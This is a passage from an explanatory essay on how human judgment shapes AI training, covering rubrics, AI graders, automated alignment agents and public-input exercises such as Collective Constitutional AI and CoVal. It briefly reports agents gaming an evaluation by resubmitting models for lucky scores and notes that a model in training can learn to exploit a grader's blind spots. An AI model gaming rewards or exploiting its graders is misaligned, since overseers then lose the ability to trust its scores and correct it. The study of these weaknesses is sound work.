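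OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, introduced in May 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes a major revision to outside feedback and the company's own research. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". As at Anthropic, outsiders can comment, but the company has the final say.

### What a rubric's author decides

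People outside the company usually write the rubrics, which are much more specific than constitutions. 凤凰网 describes some workers writing rubrics, others scoring them, and others using them to judge replies or write ideal answers. In training, an AI grader can apply a rubric to many more replies than people could read.

Suppose a financial adviser writes this rubric for the restaurant request:

| Criterion | Points | Plain letter | Letter suggesting written terms | The same letter with an invented study |
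|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly says yes to the brother | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sounds like one sibling writing to another | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests putting the terms in writing | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cites evidence that doesn't exist | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **6** | **10** | **5** |

The developer divides the score by ten and uses the result as the reward, so the plain letter gets 0.6 and the one suggesting written terms gets 1.0. In the idealized formula for RLHF with β = 0.1, this gap of 0.4 makes the model write the second letter 98 percent of the time if the two started out equally likely. A vote of 60 to 40 among a hundred raters also produces a gap of about 0.4, so on this one request the adviser alone has about as much influence as those hundred raters.

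The weights matter as much as the criteria. If the adviser had deducted only three points for invented evidence, the letter with the fake study would have scored 7 and beaten the plain one. The score also depends on the grader. Suppose the developer multiplies the penalty by the grader's estimate of the probability that the study is invented, as in OpenAI's formula. If that estimate is only 40 percent, the deduction is two points and the dishonest letter scores 8. It scores lower than the plain letter only if the estimate is above 80 percent.

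So a rubric's author has more influence than a rater, but mostly over one task, and the developer can reduce or cancel that influence by changing the weights, choosing a different grader, rescaling the scores or leaving the rubric out. The author may also never find out that the grader missed the invented study. Even people who write stumpers see only a model's current mistakes, not the replies it produces later while learning to score well on their rubric.

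Deadlines can weaken the author's control further. 凤凰网 reports that one retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her questions so that the chatbots couldn't answer them. As a result, some of the ideas about what makes a problem hard came from chatbots instead of the retail expert the developer was paying for.

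### How much rating do people still do?

Outsiders have only scattered figures on the mix of human ratings, AI ratings and tasks that a computer can check, such as writing software. Anthropic lists AI ratings as a normal part of training Claude but doesn't give their share. In Mu and colleagues' main comparison, human safety ratings made up about 1 percent of the reward model's data. The rest was human ratings of helpfulness, so OpenAI still depended heavily on people in that experiment.

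Spending suggests that demand for human work hasn't collapsed. In August 2026, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor's reported revenue for the first half of the year works out to about $2.3 million a day. The two figures may not count the same things, but they give no sign of a decline.

We can't infer from this spending what share of the ratings people make. A person may spend hours writing a rubric that an AI then uses to score thousands of replies, so a developer could spend more on people every year while they read a smaller fraction of what the model writes.

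### AI agents that fix other models

AI has also started to choose training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and unsupported claims, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

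The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents hadn't seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea for each of those seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

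Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison because the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which makes some lucky scores likely, while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how those ideas performed.

In another experiment, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the examples don't account for the whole score. Still, 2,400 is far fewer than the more than 1.4 million human comparisons Meta used to train Llama 2.

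People contributed to the agents' work mainly by choosing the faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way, with people deciding what to measure, agents searching for methods, and people refining the best ones. The supervision was also largely automated. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code before each run and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

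Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can't work on a fault that nobody has a test for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the only warning before the launch was its testers' vague unease. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that results from hard-to-check research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, so a developer would wrongly believe it had made its model safe.

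### Readable rules and unread replies

This arguably makes human control clearer, because a principle is much easier to examine than 1.4 million comparisons, which nobody can summarize even with access to all of them. If a published policy required a model to give everyone a US hotline number, a reader in Nairobi could quickly point out the mistake. In an interview with Lawfare, Askell said that publishing the constitution helps people tell whether bad behavior was intended or was a training mistake.

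Readers also know whom to question about the constitution. Sibarium could examine the moral views of the people behind it, and Carlsmith discussed how to write such documents in a Yale Law School talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Nobody could examine the views of ten thousand anonymous contractors in the same way. People in Askell's position also come much closer than a rater to meeting the conditions for effective oversight, since they can change the principles and have far better access to the model.

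However, the public can't read all the rules. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, on subjects such as medical advice. Jankowski, who writes about the constitution on a personal website, notes that these aren't published and expects commercial and regulatory pressure to affect them first. Askell and colleagues say the guidelines may reflect commercial, legal and reputational concerns but should never conflict with the constitution. Outsiders can't check whether the guidelines conflict with it. Knowing who wrote a rule also doesn't give outsiders the power to change it.

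The opposing argument is that AI feedback removes a check because fewer people read what the model writes. How much this matters depends on what the raters were doing. If they only reproduced the staff's judgment, as in Coyne's extension role, the designers could already overrule them, so replacing them with a model does little to weaken the check on the company's values. The loss is greater if raters could report problems the designers hadn't foreseen, because an AI grader answers the questions on its list and may not report a fault the list doesn't cover.

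A single AI grader also repeats its mistakes. One that is 94 percent accurate gets about 6,000 of every 100,000 judgments wrong, and many of those errors probably have the same cause. The model in training can learn to exploit that weakness, just as it can learn to fool human raters. Human raters share blind spots too, but a varied workforce may include someone who notices the problem.

In OpenAI's experiment, the raters got the hotline wrong and the researchers caught the mistake. That supports putting a few well-informed people in charge, as long as they keep reading the replies. If those few people had written the US number into the policy themselves, the grader would have rewarded it every time. A rater in Kenya would probably have noticed that the number was no use there, but a developer that relied on the grader wouldn't have had such a rater.

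## Which arrangements give human judgment real force?

A rater in Nairobi may point out that a US hotline number is useless in Kenya, but this helps only if somebody has to take notice. Developers and researchers have tried several ways of giving outside judgment more weight. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests examining who takes part in such arrangements at which stage, which design decisions they can influence, and how their input affects the outcome. Most of the experiments recruited members of the public rather than data workers. They show how a developer can use people's judgments when it sets out to do so, but it may treat its raters' judgments quite differently.

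### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used the answers to train a model. They recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, roughly matching the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after voting on 30.

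They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive material, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution can't fulfill, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. They then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

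A statement needed a score of about 0.72, a cutoff the researchers chose so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with equal support in both groups needed 85 percent in each. Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to group A, and 95 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B agree with a statement. It has 87 percent support overall, but it scores 0.67 and fails.

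The scoring in this process makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits the larger group only by leaving out contested rules. The constitution therefore doesn't settle those questions, and the decisions go back to the model and the company that trains it.

The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well on tests of language and math, and paid raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias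 in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

As a group, these participants had causal power that ordinary raters lack, because any rule with enough support in both groups went into training. They knew much less about the consequences, since they voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle. The participants also had no say in what the model should do when two rules conflict, so they couldn't have settled whether respecting the user's decision about the restaurant matters more than mentioning the risk.

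The model was a research experiment, and little of this reached the public. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic has since replaced that list of principles with its current constitution. The experts it consulted came from law, philosophy, theology and psychology, according to The Decoder. They may well give better advice than a survey, but Anthropic decides which experts to ask and what to do with their answers.

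### OpenAI's survey and its internal review

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants judged actual replies instead of abstract rules, which gave them better epistemic access than the Americans who voted on Polis, although OpenAI chose the prompts.

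A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data related to human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

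OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read participants' preferences, and in the other, an AI system looked for patterns. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

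Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what happened to three of the ideas. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already intended to allow but postponed until it had better safeguards.

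OpenAI's caution about tailored political content seems reasonable. A participant who likes one tailored campaign message can't tell from a ranking task how ten million of them would affect an election. Still, when the public and the company disagreed about tailored messages, the company's view prevailed. OpenAI has presented such exercises as a way "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but "consultation" would be more accurate than "control" when the company can reject whatever people ask for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. It finds clear evidence that major companies have explored democratic methods, but its assessment is that they haven't meaningfully adopted them.

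For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Kirk and colleagues recruited about 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate replies, and linked each person's ratings to their background and stated preferences. A developer could use it to find out whether replies that please Americans annoy people elsewhere. But PRISM is a research dataset, and no developer has to act on it. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) warns that participants can in this way become mere "data generators" who have no part in design decisions.

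### Methods that keep disagreement

The voting on Polis produced little conflict. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points, roughly 87 percent to 12. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the agreement behind a single aligned model an "illusion of consensus". Both findings could be right, because nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about which of two letters to the brother is more respectful.

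Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for software that detects toxic comments, is designed for such disagreements. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer must specify, in words that Coyne quotes, "which people or groups" should determine the result and "in what proportion". The system then combines that jury's predicted verdicts.

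Suppose a tenth of annotators have lost money in a family business. Seventy percent of them want the letter to the brother to include a warning, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Overall, 43 percent want the warning, so a majority vote leaves it out. If the developer instead reserves half of the jury's seats for people who have lost money this way, 55 percent of the jury wants the warning and it goes in, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed.

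A developer that takes an ordinary majority vote is also choosing whose judgment counts, but it can easily overlook this or present the result as neutral. Jury learning requires the developer to make that choice explicitly, and outsiders can criticize it if the developer publishes it. The method can also give a minority more causal power. But it doesn't give annotators more self-control, because the jury is made up of predicted jurors, who can't ask for more information or reconsider after seeing how the model behaves. Coyne also describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority in training to whichever groups the model is serving worst. The developer then doesn't have to set each group's share, though it still has to decide which groups to count.

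In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's survey to record people's reasons as well as their choices. Participants rated criteria for a good reply to each prompt and could write their own. The dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and its full version keeps criteria that conflict with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for relevant Islamic context.

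The researchers score a reply by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts only twice as much as one with the same average that a single participant wrote and rated. This gives one person, whether thoughtful or eccentric, far more influence than a vote among hundreds would.

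When the researchers tested the scores on new replies, participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 percent of the time, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. Unlike with an ordinary preference score, anyone can see which criteria produced the result. A critic who thinks a criterion is wrong can remove it and check whether the ranking of models changes. But Hitzig and colleagues offer the dataset as a tool for measuring models and studying disagreement, and they don't report that OpenAI trained a released model on it.

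### Different raters for different questions

A developer could also stop asking the same people to judge everything. Coyne proposes splitting rating into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. Applied to the letter to the brother, the proposal might work like this:

| Question | Who would judge it |
|---|---|
| Should the letter sound warm or formal? | Raters who follow the company's preferences, perhaps with evidence about what customers like |
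| Is the claim about how often restaurants fail correct? | Specialists |
| Would a joke about the brother's last business be offensive? | People who represent the community or know it well |
| Should the model warn an adult who has already decided? | The company, or a representative panel whose decision binds it |

By Coyne's reasoning, the last question could go either way because reasonable people disagree about it and no independent standard settles the matter.

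This arrangement mainly improves epistemic access, since people judge only what they are in a position to know. Coyne cites research in which rating each aspect of a reply separately worked better than giving one overall rating. Developers have already done a little of this. In 2022, for example, Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The full scheme would take more computing power, and no developer is known to have tried it.

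Somebody also has to combine the separate judgments. Suppose the panel's ratings favor the plain letter by 0.4 points and the specialists' ratings favor the letter with the warning by 0.6. If the panel's ratings get a weight of w and the specialists' get 1 − w, the plain letter wins whenever w is more than 0.6. An engineer who changes w from 0.55 to 0.65 reverses the outcome without overruling anybody's rating. Coyne acknowledges this problem but replies that any single reward already contains such weights, and that usually nobody has discussed them. He suggests asking whether the company, people with relevant knowledge or representatives of the public should set the weights, just as one would ask about the ratings.

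### Oversight as a job

All of these arrangements concern whose judgment counts. Cedric Faas, who led the drone experiment on responsibility, has also studied what people need to do oversight well. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with three people each. The participants, computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience, had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

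Most of them started by regrading every answer themselves, which they soon found hopeless and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. They were happier when they concentrated on cases where they could make a difference, such as students whom the AI had narrowly failed. They then designed paper versions of the software they would have liked. The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and arrived at twelve considerations for designers, which they relate to the four conditions for effective oversight:

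- For causal power, the researchers point only to overseers' sense that their contribution is meaningful, which isn't the same as being able to change the outcome.
- For epistemic access, the software can show where the AI tends to be uncertain, make the overseer's role clear, and report how each intervention changed the results.
- For self-control, overseers can choose which cases to examine and put difficult ones aside for later. Varied work also helps them stay attentive.
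- For fitting intentions, the software can point overseers to the cases that matter most to the people affected and let them discuss odd ones with colleagues.

Two groups also left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that users wouldn't go back to regrading everything. The researchers warn that these aims can conflict. For example, too much freedom can leave people unsure what their job is, and constantly showing them unchecked answers can overwhelm them.

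As in this setting, data workers read a lot of AI output under time pressure and easily get bored. But the graders had a sample solution, knew what the system was for, and worked on the assumption that they could correct its decisions. A rater comparing two letters usually has none of these advantages. Faas and colleagues also didn't build the software or test whether it helped people catch more errors, and twelve people are too few to show what overseers want in general. The study is most useful as a list of things to try. For example, a vendor could let raters spend an hour a week on any pattern that worried them, show them what the developer did about it, and measure whether they found more faults than raters with ordinary tasks.

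### What companies disclose

Outsiders can assess the public-input exercises because the organizers published so much about them. Huang and colleagues released the participants' statements and the code that helped turn them into a constitution, so anyone can see what the researchers dropped or reworded. They also disclosed in one sentence, without revealing any secrets, that the raters who compared their models were in the United States, came from Surge AI's platform, and earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

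Developers usually say less about the workers behind their commercial models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a short passage on crowd workers. The passage says that they compare replies, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, and that Anthropic uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. It gives no wages, number of workers or guidelines. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by academic researchers, included workers' wages, locations, instructions and labor protections among its criteria in 2023.

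The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with AI companies among its members, has published guidance advising companies that buy data work to pay at least the local living wage, test tasks in a pilot before launching them, give workers clear instructions and communicate with them regularly. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a student project that recommended telling workers what an assignment involves and offering them less toxic work as an alternative. These measures would help with self-control and give workers some of the knowledge they lack. But they give workers no power over the model, and companies can ignore the recommendations.

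To judge whether raters act as a check, outsiders would need to know, for example, how many raters objected to a guideline last year and how many of those objections led to a change. A developer could publish both numbers without naming clients or revealing unreleased products.

### Costs, and why contractors should have a say at all

Giving people more influence takes time and can increase the risk of leaks. OpenAI found that its researcher noticed things the automated method missed, but that reading so carefully wouldn't scale to many more participants. Leaks were a small problem in the public exercises, which asked about general behavior and used invented prompts. They would be a much bigger problem if a developer let a panel examine an unreleased model, which is when the panel's judgment would be most useful.

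Inconsistent labels are also a problem, because a developer can't train a model to satisfy criteria that contradict each other. Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version of their dataset with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, but acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the experiments in democratic decision-making that OpenAI funded ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants, and difficulty combining views on polarizing issues.

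The hardest objection is that raters have no obvious right to decide a product's values. Nobody elected them, they aren't a cross-section of the public, and the company has to answer for what it sells. These are good reasons not to give them the final decision. A representative panel has a better claim to decide contested questions, but its members see only a handful of prompts once. Raters see thousands of replies, so they are more likely to notice when a rule is working badly. It therefore makes sense for a panel to help choose the standard and for raters to report where it fails.

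Such reports would have some force if the developer had to respond to them. For example, it could promise that if a fifth of the raters who pass its attention checks object to a guideline, it will suspend the guideline and answer in writing within two weeks. On a project with 500 such raters, that would take 100 objections, so a few unreasonable or malicious raters couldn't trigger it. The developer could still reinstate the guideline, and would remain responsible for it, but it could no longer overlook the objection or treat it as noise. Training would sometimes stop for a bad reason. Suspending a safety guideline could also be dangerous, so the developer might keep safety guidelines in force while it prepared its answer. Raters would also need protection from losing their work for objecting, which California's whistleblower law for AI developers doesn't give contractors.
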